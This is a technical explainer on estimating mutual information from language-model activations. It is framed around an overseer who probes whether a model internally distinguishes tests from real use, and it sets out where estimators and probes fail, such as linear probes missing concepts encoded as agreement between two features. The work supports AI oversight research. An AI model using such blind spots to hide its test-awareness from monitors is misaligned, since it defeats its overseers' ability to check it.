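This version of entropy, for continuous variables, can be negative. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, derived how far the log determinant of an estimated covariance matrix tends to be from the true value. If the overseer keeps only 400 of the 4,096 numbers and a class has 800 texts, the estimated entropy for that class is, by their formula, about 89 bits too low on average. The overseer can correct for this average error, but the corrected entropy still has a standard error of about 0.85 bits, which is nearly as large as the label's entropy.

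This error approaches zero only if the number of texts grows faster than the number of dimensions. Cai and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate the log-determinant consistently when there are more dimensions than samples. This holds even if we know that all the variances are equal and all the correlations are zero, because a tiny error in the common variance adds up over thousands of dimensions.

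Prediction is easier than estimating an entropy, since the probe only needs the ratio between two densities. It still needs an invertible matrix, which the overseer can obtain by shrinkage:

Σ(λ) = (1 − λ) S + λ diag(S)

S is the estimated covariance matrix, diag(S) is S with the covariances between different numbers set to zero, and λ is between 0 and 1. With two texts and two numbers per text, for instance, the points always lie on a line, so the estimated correlation is +1 or −1 and the determinant of S is zero. If both variances are 1, setting λ to 0.1 shrinks the correlation to ±0.9 and raises the determinant to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

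The overseer can choose λ by the loss on the development set. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did something similar with a Bayesian prior built around a diagonal matrix, because their Gaussians could otherwise break down when there were more dimensions than examples. The overseer can also share one covariance matrix between the classes, or project the activations onto a few directions chosen on the training texts. Projecting may lose information but can't add any, so the held-out bound for the projected activations also holds for the full ones.

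### Estimates below zero

Including another dimension of an activation can't reduce the true information, because a reader can ignore it. But Torroba Hennigen and colleagues saw their estimates start to fall after a certain number of dimensions, which they attributed to dimensions that aren't Gaussian. They therefore reported the highest estimate for any subset of the dimensions, since the full vector holds at least as much information as any subset. Strictly, the subset should be chosen without looking at the final test set.

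The fall can be large. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) tested the Gaussian probe on 29 combinations of language and grammatical property in multilingual BERT. They divided each estimate by the label's entropy, so the highest possible value was 1. For sets of up to 500 dimensions, they averaged over 100 random choices.

| Number of dimensions | Gaussian probe | Linear probe |
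|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| 50 | −1.20 | −0.18 |
| 100 | −3.97 | −0.06 |
| 250 | −61.70 | 0.24 |
| 500 | −413.80 | 0.59 |
| 768 | −1,067.08 | 0.78 |

For an evenly split yes-or-no label, a value of −1,067 would mean an average loss of 1,068 bits per label. The loss can only be that large if the probe assigns some correct answers a probability of practically zero. The standard deviation was 2,420, larger than the average, so a minority of very bad cases probably accounts for much of the loss.

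Negative values don't contradict the bound. The true information is at least −1,067 times the entropy, which is correct but useless. The linear probe's 0.78 shows that the information was there. (Stańczak and colleagues trained that probe on all 768 dimensions and set the missing ones to zero for the smaller sets, which helps explain its low scores there.)

The Gaussian probe was also often more accurate than Stańczak and colleagues' own method, so they blamed poor calibration and dimensions that the Gaussian model fits badly. Small errors in a Gaussian's variances and correlations add up across hundreds of dimensions, which can make the log-odds very large in either direction. Temperature scaling would probably have recovered much of the information, and stronger shrinkage might also have helped, since they used only a weak prior. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 would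 at least have kept the loss below 6.65 bits.

### Treating the label as Gaussian too

A different approach does without a probe. If the activation and the label were jointly Gaussian, their mutual information would depend only on covariances:

I(Y; A) = ½ log₂(det Σ_A · det Σ_Y / det Σ_AY)

Σ_A and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the activation and the label, and Σ_AY is the matrix for both together. The formula comes from adding the Gaussian entropies of A and Y and subtracting the entropy of the pair. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows*, also give an equivalent form:

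I(Y; A) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²)

The ρᵢ are canonical correlations. To find the first, we look for the weighted sum of the numbers in A and the weighted sum of the numbers in Y that correlate most strongly with each other. Each later pair of sums must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A yes-or-no label is a single number, so there is only one pair, and ρ is the correlation between the label and its best linear prediction. (Its square is the share of variance explained.)

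To see how this fails, suppose that one number in the activation is +A for tests and −A for real use, plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. Here A is simply a size. The squared correlation is A²/(1 + A²), so the formula gives ½ log₂(1 + A²). The exact answer for two equally likely values in Gaussian noise appears in Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*. Rearranged and in bits, it is

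I(Y; A) = 1 − average of log₂(1 + e^(−2A(A + z)))

where z is the noise. The average is the expected loss of the best possible probe.

| A | Accuracy of the best guess | Joint-Gaussian formula (bits) | True information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.66 | 0.99 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 3.33 | 1.00 |

The formula is nearly exact for weak signals. Guo and colleagues note that when the noise dominates, only the variance of the input matters, not the shape of its distribution. The shape matters a great deal when the signal is strong. A Gaussian variable can take any value, so a cleaner signal always reveals more about it. But the label has only two values, so once the signal distinguishes them, there is nothing more to learn. The formula is therefore least accurate for the concepts that a model represents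 most clearly.

Butakov and colleagues prove that the formula is a lower bound if A and Y are each Gaussian, even if they aren't jointly Gaussian, but a yes-or-no label is never Gaussian.

The formula's estimate can also be far too low. In the example with values near 0 for real use and near ±10 for tests, the correlation with the label is zero, so the formula gives 0 bits. If the noise again has a variance of 1, the number holds almost the full bit. A probe with one Gaussian per class would give an estimate of about 0.86 bits.

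The Gaussian formula can also fail when both variables have many dimensions. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) found that the canonical-correlation formula matched the true mutual information on Gaussian data but failed when they cubed one variable. On 500-dimensional data from a nonlinear network, the estimate kept rising as they included more canonical pairs.

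### Keeping the label discrete

We can avoid a Gaussian label by writing the information as the entropy of all the activations minus the average entropy within each class:

I(Y; A) = H(A) − Σ π(y) H(A | Y = y)

*A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* describes two ways to calculate the first term after fitting a Gaussian to each class. One is to calculate the entropy of the mixture itself, which has no closed formula and requires numerical integration. The other is a shortcut that fits one more Gaussian to all the data. In the ±A example, the shortcut gives ½ log₂(1 + A²) again, so it has the same fault. It overestimates the entropy because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, and two well-separated clusters have much less.

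With many dimensions, estimation error makes the shortcut even less accurate. Suppose the overseer applies it to 400 numbers per text that are pure noise, with 800 texts per class. The estimated entropy is about 89 bits too low within each class but only about 40 bits too low overall, because the overall estimate uses all 1,600 texts. Without a correction, the overseer would find about 49 bits of information about a 1-bit label in data that contain none.

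The neuroimaging paper also proposes repairing the shortcut by ranking all the values of a number and replacing each with the value a standard Gaussian would have at that rank. This keeps the information the same and makes the overall distribution Gaussian, so the first term is correct. Within each class, the Gaussian formula can overestimate the entropy but not underestimate it, so the result is a lower bound on the information. If the two classes are completely separate, for instance, it gives 0.73 bits instead of 1.

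This guarantee doesn't extend to several numbers at once, because numbers that are each Gaussian may not be jointly Gaussian. If two numbers each separate the classes completely and are independent within each class, the same calculation gives 1.09 bits. With ten such numbers, it gives 2.1 bits.

Using the exact mixture instead of the shortcut keeps the estimate at or below 1 bit, but still doesn't make it a lower bound. It measures the information in the fitted model, and Gaussians fitted to a few hundred texts in hundreds of dimensions can look almost completely separate even if the labels are random. The held-out set protects the probe's bound from this, because a false separation leads to confident mistakes there and a high loss.

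A fitted Gaussian model is therefore best used as a probe. In the example with A = 3, the overseer can put the same estimated averages and variances into either the joint-Gaussian formula or Bayes' rule. The formula gives 1.66 bits. Bayes' rule gives probabilities with an expected loss of about 0.006 bits, and therefore a lower bound of 0.99 bits. The overseer can put the same kinds of interval on this bound as on any other probe's.

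## General mutual information estimators and their proven limits

The overseer's label has two values and a known entropy, so a probe's held-out loss is enough to bound the information activations carry about it. It is harder to estimate how much information they carry about a reviewer's rating of each text's realism on a continuous scale from 0 to 100, how many bits layer 20 shares with layer 60, or how much of the input text a layer retains. The entropies in these cases are unknown, and activations have thousands of dimensions.

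General estimators need only a sample of pairs (x, y), such as activations and their ratings. They all become unreliable when the mutual information is large or the variables have many dimensions.

### Counting cells and neighbours

The oldest approach is binning. We divide the range of each variable into cells, count how many of the N pairs fall into each combination, and put the observed frequencies into the definition of mutual information:

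Î = Σ (n(a,b)/N) log₂( N · n(a,b) / (n(a) n(b)) )

Here n(a,b) is the number of pairs with x in cell a and y in cell b, n(a) is the number with x in cell a, and n(b) is the number with y in cell b.

Suppose the overseer takes 1,600 texts, half of them tests, and bins numbers that are pure noise. With one number in ten equally filled bins, the formula gives about 0.004 bits about the label on average, close to the correct value of zero. With four independent numbers, each binned the same way, there are 10,000 cells, and the formula gives about 0.92 bits. About 85% of the texts are alone in their cells, so their cells seem to determine their labels perfectly. Wider bins reduce this error but also blur real differences.

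Nearest-neighbour methods adapt the size of the cells to the data. The best known is KSG, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. It takes three steps:

1. For each pair, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distances in x and in y.
2. Count how many other pairs are closer than this in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y).
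3. Calculate Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the result is in nats. If x and y are independent, n_x · n_y / N is roughly k, so the terms cancel. If they are closely related, pairs that are close in x are also close in y, so the counts are small and the estimate is high. But both counts are at least k − 1, so the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k). With 1,600 texts and k = 3, this limit is about 9.3 bits.

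KSG works well with few dimensions, but with many, the distances it uses depend mostly on dimensions unrelated to the relationship being measured. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, tested this on Gaussian data in which a single pair of dimensions shared 1 bit and the rest were noise. With 13 or more dimensions, KSG did not come within 0.1 bits of the true value at any sample size up to 10,000.

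### Learned critics

Another family of estimators trains a neural network, the critic, to give each pair a score T(x, y). It trains on true pairs and on shuffled pairs, in which each x comes with the y of a different example. The more easily the critic can distinguish the two, the more information x and y share. The ideal score is the logarithm of how many times more common a pair is among true pairs than among shuffled ones, and its average over true pairs is the mutual information.

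Four versions are in common use. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) compares the first three and introduces SMILE.

| Estimator | What the critic is trained to maximise, in nats |
|---|---|
| MINE | average T on true pairs − ln(average e^T on shuffled pairs) |
| NWJ | average T on true pairs − average e^(T−1) on shuffled pairs |
| InfoNCE | average over i of ln[ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ)) ] |
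| SMILE | as for MINE, but with T limited to between −τ and τ in the second term |

In InfoNCE, n is the batch size, the number of pairs the critic compares at once. If half the texts in a batch are tests and a perfect critic gives very high scores whenever the label fits the activation, the true pair's e^T is twice the batch average, so the estimate is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is correct.

The same calculation shows that an InfoNCE estimate can't exceed log n for a batch of n pairs. The true pair's score is one of the n scores in the average, so it can't be more than n times that average. The limit is 7 bits for a batch of 128, and it rises by only 1 bit each time the batch doubles, while the number of scores to calculate quadruples. Reaching 20 bits would take a batch of about a million pairs and a trillion scores.

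MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but their estimates can be very unstable. Suppose x has a million equally common values, each paired with its own y, so that x and y share about 20 bits of information. The ideal e^T is a million for a matching pair and zero for any other. Only one shuffled pair in a million matches, so 1,600 shuffled pairs will almost certainly contain no match, and the average of e^T over them will be zero instead of the correct value of 1.

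Song and Ermon proved that, even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in nats and n is the number of shuffled pairs. For MINE, they proved the same growth in the limit of large samples. With 1,600 shuffled pairs, the NWJ bound gives:

| True information (bits) | Smallest possible standard deviation (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
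| 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 37 |

An imperfect critic can have a lower variance, but its bound is then looser. SMILE is designed to make this tradeoff by clipping the scores so that a rare match can't dominate the average. But clipping can make the second term too small and push the estimate above the true value. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied SMILE to data with 8 bits of information, its overestimate grew with the sample size.

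### Entropy models, diffusion and trained estimators

McAllester and Stratos proposed estimating the information as a difference between two losses:

Î = loss of a model of x alone − loss of a model of x given y

Suppose a language model's average loss on a news article is 1,200 bits, or 1,150 bits when it is also given the headline. The estimated mutual information between headline and article is then 50 bits. Each loss is an ordinary average, so rare matches don't cause the trouble they cause in MINE. But a 1% error in either loss changes the estimate by about 12 bits. In Song and Ermon's tests, methods that model the distributions themselves did badly when the mutual information was low, even when the variables were independent.

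Diffusion-based estimators avoid calculating a density. The researcher gradually adds noise to x and trains a network to predict the score, the direction in which the noisy x would become more probable. The network learns to do this both with and without y. If y is irrelevant, the two predictions are the same. MINDE, the best-known method of this kind, adds up their squared difference over all noise levels:

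I(X; Y) ≈ ½ ∫ g(t)² · average ‖s(x_t, t, y) − s(x_t, t)‖² dt

Here x_t is x after noise has built up for time t, g(t) sets how fast the noise builds up, and s is the predicted direction.

A more recent idea is to train a network to estimate mutual information directly. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) generated 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information. Their network takes a whole dataset as input and is trained to minimise the squared error of its estimate. On small samples, its average squared error was about a tenth of KSG's for families of distributions seen in training, and about a fifth for new families. A second version also gives an interval for the estimate, without further training for each new dataset.

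The ideal network of this kind outputs the average mutual information among the training datasets that resemble the one it is given, so its estimate depends on the researchers' choice of training data. They trained on datasets with 10 to 500 pairs and 2 to 32 dimensions, and accuracy fell when a dataset both came from a new distribution family and had more dimensions than those in training. An overseer would have to compress activations of 4,096 numbers before using the network.

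### What N samples can't guarantee

McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on every method that comes with a guarantee. Suppose a method takes N pairs and reports a lower bound that is correct with at least 99% probability, whatever the distribution. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the reported bound is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with at least 96% probability. This holds even if the true information is thousands of bits.

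The reason is that a sample can miss a rare event that would change the answer. Mutual information is the divergence between the distribution of true pairs, P, and that of shuffled pairs, Q. Suppose we know P perfectly but have only N samples from Q. A mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise gives every pair at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the divergence from P to the mixture is at most ln N. But there is at least a one-in-four chance that N draws from the mixture include none from P, in which case they look exactly like draws from Q. A method that often gave more than ln N on samples from Q would therefore overestimate the divergence too often on samples from the mixture.

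The proof of the 2 ln N + 5 bound relies on rare values and doesn't assume that we know P. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a guaranteed lower bound on the information is also one on the entropy. Suppose all 1,600 values in a sample are different. They might come from an unlimited supply, or from a pool of 380 million values, where 1,600 draws would contain a repeat only about 0.3% of the time. A pool of that size has at most 28.5 bits of entropy, so no method can safely give a higher lower bound. For the general proof, McAllester and Stratos keep a distribution's most common values and spread the remaining probability over a finite pool too large for repeats to be likely.

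They also found an error in the 2018 paper that introduced MINE. The proof that a moderate number of samples is enough for accurate estimates applied Hoeffding's inequality as if e^T had the same range as T, but the range of e^T is exponentially larger.

For 1,600 texts, the ceiling is 28.5 bits. The ceiling matters for whole texts or activations, but never for a yes-or-no concept, which has at most 1 bit. A method would need about 90 trillion pairs to guarantee 100 bits of mutual information.

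The theorem does not apply to a method that uses knowledge about the distribution. Suppose the overseer puts a random 100-bit key into each prompt, and a probe recovers the key from the activation in all 1,600 held-out prompts. Because the overseer chose the variable, it knows that the key's entropy is exactly 100 bits. It can then use Fano's inequality to get a lower bound on the mutual information between the key and the activation of about 99.8 bits with 95% confidence, which no general estimator could provide.

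The theorem also allows accurate estimates that come without a guarantee. Estimates based on differences of entropies or on diffusion models can exceed the ceiling and may be close to the true value, but the sample cannot rule out that they are far too high.

### How the estimators compare

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) compares nearest-neighbour methods, learned critics and MINDE on data whose true mutual information is known. Each family did best on some of the data, and none worked on all of it.

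| Family | Did well | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Few dimensions, small samples | Too slow on raw images and on embeddings of 512 numbers |
| Learned critics | Low information, or images already compressed by another network | High information, and raw images |
| Diffusion (MINDE) | High information in many dimensions | Small samples, where it tended to overestimate, and embeddings of 512 numbers, where it was unstable |

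Estimates were much more accurate when the data was compressed first. Foresti and colleagues paired images of the same class so that the true mutual information was known. With ten classes, it was about 2.3 nats. On raw images of digits, MINE was off by 0.40 nats and NWJ by 1.36. On photographs that a trained network had reduced to 512 numbers, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were all within 0.05 nats of the true value.

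Model activations may be harder for these estimators. Gowri and colleagues ran a similar test on embeddings of 1,024 numbers from a protein language model, with about 4,400 samples and up to 1 bit of shared information. MINE and InfoNCE almost never detected any of it. KSG ranked the datasets well but underestimated the values. One likely reason for the difference is that the photo network had learned to separate the classes used in the test, whereas the protein model had learned to predict sequences.

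Gowri and colleagues got better estimates by compressing the variables first. Using half of the data, they trained networks to reduce x and y to eight numbers each. Other networks had to reconstruct both variables from these numbers. They then applied the KSG estimator to the other half of the data, in compressed form. In their Gaussian test with one related pair of dimensions, 4,000 samples were enough for up to 50 dimensions. This advantage disappeared when every dimension carried part of the information.

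MINDE was the only method tested that tracked very high mutual information. On 64-dimensional Gaussian data with 128 nats of information, it estimated about 100 nats. Its estimate fell to about 50 when Foresti and colleagues converted the same data to uniform distributions, which leaves the true information unchanged. MINDE also has to start from a small amount of noise, which can erase fine differences that carry much of the information.

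Some problems are hard for any estimator. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 6.56 nats of information. An error of one millionth in the correlation, roughly the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, changes the answer by about half a nat.

### A protocol with error bars

Abdelaleem and colleagues developed a procedure that can report that it has failed. It works with any of the learned critics, but they recommend starting with InfoNCE because it is the most stable. Their critic turns x and y into short vectors and compares these. The steps are:

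1. Train the critic and stop where the estimate on held-out pairs peaks. Report the estimate on the training pairs at that point.
2. Lengthen the critic's vectors until the estimate stops rising.
3. Divide the data at random into 2 equal parts, then 3, and so on up to 10, and repeat the estimate on each part.
4. Plot the average estimate against the number of parts. If the points lie on a line, extend it to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data.
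5. Report that value with an interval based on the scatter between parts. If the points curve, report that the estimate failed.

Step 4 assumes that the error is proportional to one over the sample size, so halving the data doubles the error. If the overseer found 0.70 bits with all the data, 0.75 with halves and 0.80 with thirds, extrapolating the line to an infinite sample would give 0.65 bits.

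On 500-dimensional data generated from 10 hidden variables, the procedure recovered the true 4 bits from only 256 pairs. On pairs of noisy digit images, it estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, and the true value was about 3.3. If InfoNCE comes close to its ceiling, Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend a larger batch and a version of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's vectors. Unlike plain SMILE, that version stayed accurate on the 8-bit data.

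All this depends on the relationship between x and y having few dimensions, even if x and y themselves have many. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread 4 bits over 500 hidden variables, 100,000 pairs were not enough. A yes-or-no concept should usually meet this condition, because everything an activation reveals about it can be expressed as a single number, the probability of "yes". We have much less reason to expect the relationship between two layers to meet it.

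The interval isn't a guarantee either. Step 1 uses the training pairs, which a critic can overfit, so the result is no longer a lower bound like the one a held-out loss provides. A critic that is too simple can also produce a straight line that leads to the wrong value.

### A dispute caused by binning

Estimates of mutual information between parts of a network were central to a dispute over why deep learning works. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has two phases, in which a layer's information about the input first rises as the network fits its data, then falls as the network discards irrelevant detail. They argued that the second phase, compression, helps networks do well on new examples. This became known as the information-bottleneck theory of deep learning.

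In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues argued that neither claim holds in general. The original network used tanh, a function whose output is between −1 and 1. When they replaced it with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the fall largely disappeared. A reply quoted in *Information Bottleneck* (2021) stated that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases.

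Both sides had relied mainly on binning. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true information couldn't have changed in the original tanh network. The network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, and almost any setting of its weights gives each one a different activation. Every layer therefore had exactly 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. If the inputs had been continuous, the information would have been infinite. With small enough bins, the estimates approached a constant 12 bits.

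The binned estimates tracked clustering. As the weights of a tanh network grow, more of its outputs approach −1 or 1 and fall into the outermost bins, which no longer separate activations that are still different. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs don't pile up in this way.

Goldfeld and colleagues made the question meaningful by training networks with Gaussian noise in every hidden layer, which limits how finely a layer can distinguish its inputs. In a digit classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the number of errors only from 50 to 51. With noise added, the information fell in some networks, and it tracked the clustering of inputs from the same class. They also found evidence that this compression may not be what makes a network do well on new examples. The estimates required many samples even in small networks. For one such network, their theorem required 4 billion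 samples for an error of about 0.8 nats, though in practice 4 million seemed to be enough.

Later work found no simple rule for when networks compress information. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression using estimators that adapt to a layer's activity. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a study in which a ReLU network compressed only when training penalised large weights. According to the updated journal version of Saxe and colleagues' paper, networks can compress task-irrelevant information while their total information about the input keeps rising.

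An overseer who compares binned information estimates across layers could easily make the same mistake. If activations generally grow from layer to layer, fixed-width bins will separate more of them in later layers, and the estimate will rise even though the layers distinguish the same texts.

### Information between parts of a language model

Researchers have recently applied these estimators to language models, where the same problem arises. In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a MINE-type critic to estimate the mutual information between the activations of successive layers, both at the last token of a sequence and for single tokens on their own. They took the difference between the two estimates as a measure of how well a model extracts meaning, and reported that this difference increases with model size.

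One of their datasets shows why this is hard to interpret. It contains all 303,600 ordered lists of four different countries drawn from 25, with a comma after each country. If every list has its own activation, the last token's activations in successive layers share log₂ 303,600 = 18.2 bits, except at the start, where the last token is always the same comma. A single country carries log₂ 25 = 4.6 bits. The true difference between the two is therefore 13.6 bits in every later layer of every model, whatever its size. Any variation between models must come from the estimator, perhaps because the critic can match some models' activations more easily.

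Chen and colleagues also found that their measure rises on lists like these only when a new item appears. Counting the possible lists gives the same pattern, since each new country adds about 4.6 bits and commas add none, so the finding is not evidence that the model understands the list.

Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, measured how well a linear decoder recovers a text's tokens from a model's activations, and converted the result to bits with Fano's inequality. In models that predict the next token, recovery improved and then declined in the late layers, which they described as forgetting. But the true information should hardly change between layers, so the tokens probably become harder for a linear decoder to extract. The conversion also assumes that all tokens are equally common, so a decoder gets credit for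 guessing the tokens that are far more common than others in real text.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to summarise each group of activations as one of a limited number of codes, then calculated the information between codes by counting how often they occurred together. The result depends on the number of codes and on what the summary leaves out, so they were more cautious and compared values only within the same experiment. They found that activations computed before the output held information about tokens well ahead when the task required it, as in finding a path through a graph. When the task depended mainly on local syntax, most of the information concerned the next token.

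The summarising network learns to preserve whatever helps it reconstruct the activations. Its codes may therefore lose a concept that accounts for only a small part of the activations' variation, even if a linear probe could easily read that concept from the activations themselves.

### Checks to run before trusting an estimate

Song and Ermon proposed three tests based on properties that true mutual information always has:

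- Independence: if x and y are unrelated, the estimate should be zero.
- Data processing: the estimate should not rise when a function of x replaces x, and should stay the same when that function is added to x.
- Additivity: two independent copies of the same pair, joined together, should give twice the estimate for one.

None of the evaluated estimators passed all three tests on images. The critics failed the additivity test when mutual information was high. MIST roughly passed the independence test but failed the other two.

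For the independence test, the overseer can shuffle the ratings among the texts and rerun the entire procedure, including any compression and choice of settings, about 100 times. If the shuffled data often give 0.3 bits, an estimate of 0.35 bits from the real data is weak evidence that the activations carry information about the ratings. For data processing, the overseer can compare the estimate for the full activation with the estimate for a projection onto 50 directions. If the projection's estimate is clearly higher, either it is too high or the estimate for the full activation is too low.

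These tests can't show that an estimate is correct, because an estimator that always returned zero would pass all three. The overseer therefore also needs data whose mutual information is known, and it should be similar to the real data in sample size and number of dimensions. For a yes-or-no label, the overseer can generate 1,600 Gaussian vectors with the covariance matrix of the real activations, after shrinkage, and shift them in opposite directions for the two labels. If the shift is one standard deviation along the direction that best separates the labels, the true mutual information is 0.49 bits, as in the earlier ±A example with A = 1.

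Gaussian data may be too easy, so the test is worth repeating with real activations. Following Gowri and colleagues, the overseer can draw two labels that agree 90% of the time and replace each with the activation of a random text that has that label. The two activations share 0.531 bits if they identify their labels perfectly and less otherwise, so an estimate well above 0.531 bits is wrong.

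## Measuring what a limited reader can extract

The overseer's linear probe removes 0.65 bits of uncertainty about whether a text is a test. So far this figure has served as a lower bound on mutual information. It also estimates how many bits the best linear probe could remove, a quantity that is easier to estimate than mutual information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines this quantity for any set V of permitted probes and calls it predictive V-information.

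### The definition

A predictive family V is a set of functions. Each one takes an activation, or no input at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every value of the label. The family's uncertainty about the label, before and after seeing the activation, is the lowest expected loss that any member can reach:

H_V(Y) = minimum over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[∅](Y))

H_V(Y | A) = minimum over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[A](Y))

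V-information is the difference between them:

I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A)

If V contains every possible function, the two minimums are the ordinary entropies and V-information is mutual information.

Xu and colleagues add a condition called optional ignorance. If any member of the family can return a given set of probabilities, some member must return those probabilities for every input. Linear probes satisfy this because their weights can all be zero, which leaves only the constant b. Probes without b can fail to detect that an input is useless and give a negative estimate. Suppose 90% of texts come from real use and the activations are noise, distributed symmetrically around zero. With no input, the reader can answer 0.9, for a loss of 0.469 bits. With the activation, a probe without b can do no better than answer 0.5 for every text, for a loss of 1 bit. The noise would then appear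 to carry −0.531 bits.

Under this condition, V-information is never negative, and it is zero if the activation and the label are independent. If the family can also output the true label frequencies, as linear probes with a constant term can, V-information can't exceed mutual information. In that case, adding predictors to the family can't lower V-information.

### How computation can add information

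Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a message encrypted with RSA, a method whose encryption key is public. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text, so the encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. A reader limited to ordinary language processing gets roughly 0 bits about those plans from the encrypted message, but many from the decrypted one.

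Decryption has therefore increased V-information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. The proof of that inequality assumes that anyone who sees A can also work out whatever is computed from A, which a limited reader may not be able to do.

V-information also depends on direction, hence the arrow in I_V(A → Y). A computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but factoring the product is believed to be infeasible for an ordinary computer. For a reader limited to fast algorithms, the primes therefore carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the related example of a pseudorandom generator. If the generator stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 128 bits of entropy, but it looks like a million random bits to a reader limited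 to fast algorithms who doesn't have the seed.

The same thing can happen inside a model. Suppose two numbers in an activation, a₁ and a₂, are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label for the concept is whether they are equal. Together they determine the label, so they contain 1 bit of information about it.

A linear probe extracts 0 bits. It computes a total, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b, and turns this into a probability of "agree". For the two cases in which the numbers agree, the totals are b + (w₁ + w₂) and b − (w₁ + w₂), which average b. For the two in which they differ, the totals are b + (w₁ − w₂) and b − (w₁ − w₂), which also average b. Weights that move the total toward the right answer in one case move it equally far toward the wrong answer in the other case of the same pair, and a confident mistake adds more to the log loss than an equally confident correct answer removes.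 The best linear probe therefore sets w₁, w₂ and b to zero, gives a probability of 0.5 each time and has a loss of 1 bit.

Accuracy is misleading here. A linear probe that answers "agree" only when both numbers are +1 is right in three cases out of four. By Fano's inequality, 75% accuracy implies at least 0.189 bits of mutual information. That bound is correct, but to get those bits a reader has to convert the probe's yes-or-no answers into calibrated probabilities, which takes the reader outside the linear family.

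A probe with two hidden units can extract the full bit. Its total is

k · [max(0, a₁ + a₂) + max(0, −a₁ − a₂) − 1]

which is k if the numbers agree and −k if they differ. With k = 10, the loss is below 0.0001 bits, and a larger k brings it as close to zero as we like. Now suppose that a later layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the result. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so a linear probe on that layer also extracts 1 bit. The mutual information was 1 bit all along.

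Something similar happened with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Garg (2026) reviews the probing results in *How High Is 0.6?*. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were only 74% accurate. When researchers relabelled the squares as belonging to the player about to move, to the opponent or to nobody, linear probes reached 99%. An occupied square is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. The colour therefore depends on whether two facts agree, which a linear probe can't compute even if the activation encodes both.

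### What a sample can guarantee

Xu and colleagues proved that a sample can pin V-information down. Suppose that no member of the family ever returns a log-probability larger than B in size. Take N labelled examples, find the best member for those examples, and calculate V-information from the sample averages. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the result differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

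R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its log-probabilities can match plus and minus signs assigned to the N examples at random. A family flexible enough to fit random signs can also fit patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. For typical families, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The guarantee is loose for a sample as small as the overseer's. If the overseer limits the size of the weights so that every probability stays between 0.01 and 0.99, then B is 6.64 bits. With 1,600 training texts and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.90 bits, and a standard bound on R for linear probes puts the first term at about 0.66 bits. The total, about 1.56 bits, is larger than the label's entropy, and reducing it to 0.1 bits would take about 390,000 texts. The calculation uses the size of the weights and activations but not the number of dimensions.

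Unrestricted mutual information has no such guarantee because of a limit that McAllester and Stratos proved, which arises because a sample may miss rare events that matter a great deal to an unlimited reader. When losses are bounded, a rare event can change the average only slightly. The guarantee for V-information also provides both upper and lower bounds. With enough data, an overseer could show that linear probes extract at most 0.7 bits, whereas a probe's loss never gives an upper bound on mutual information.

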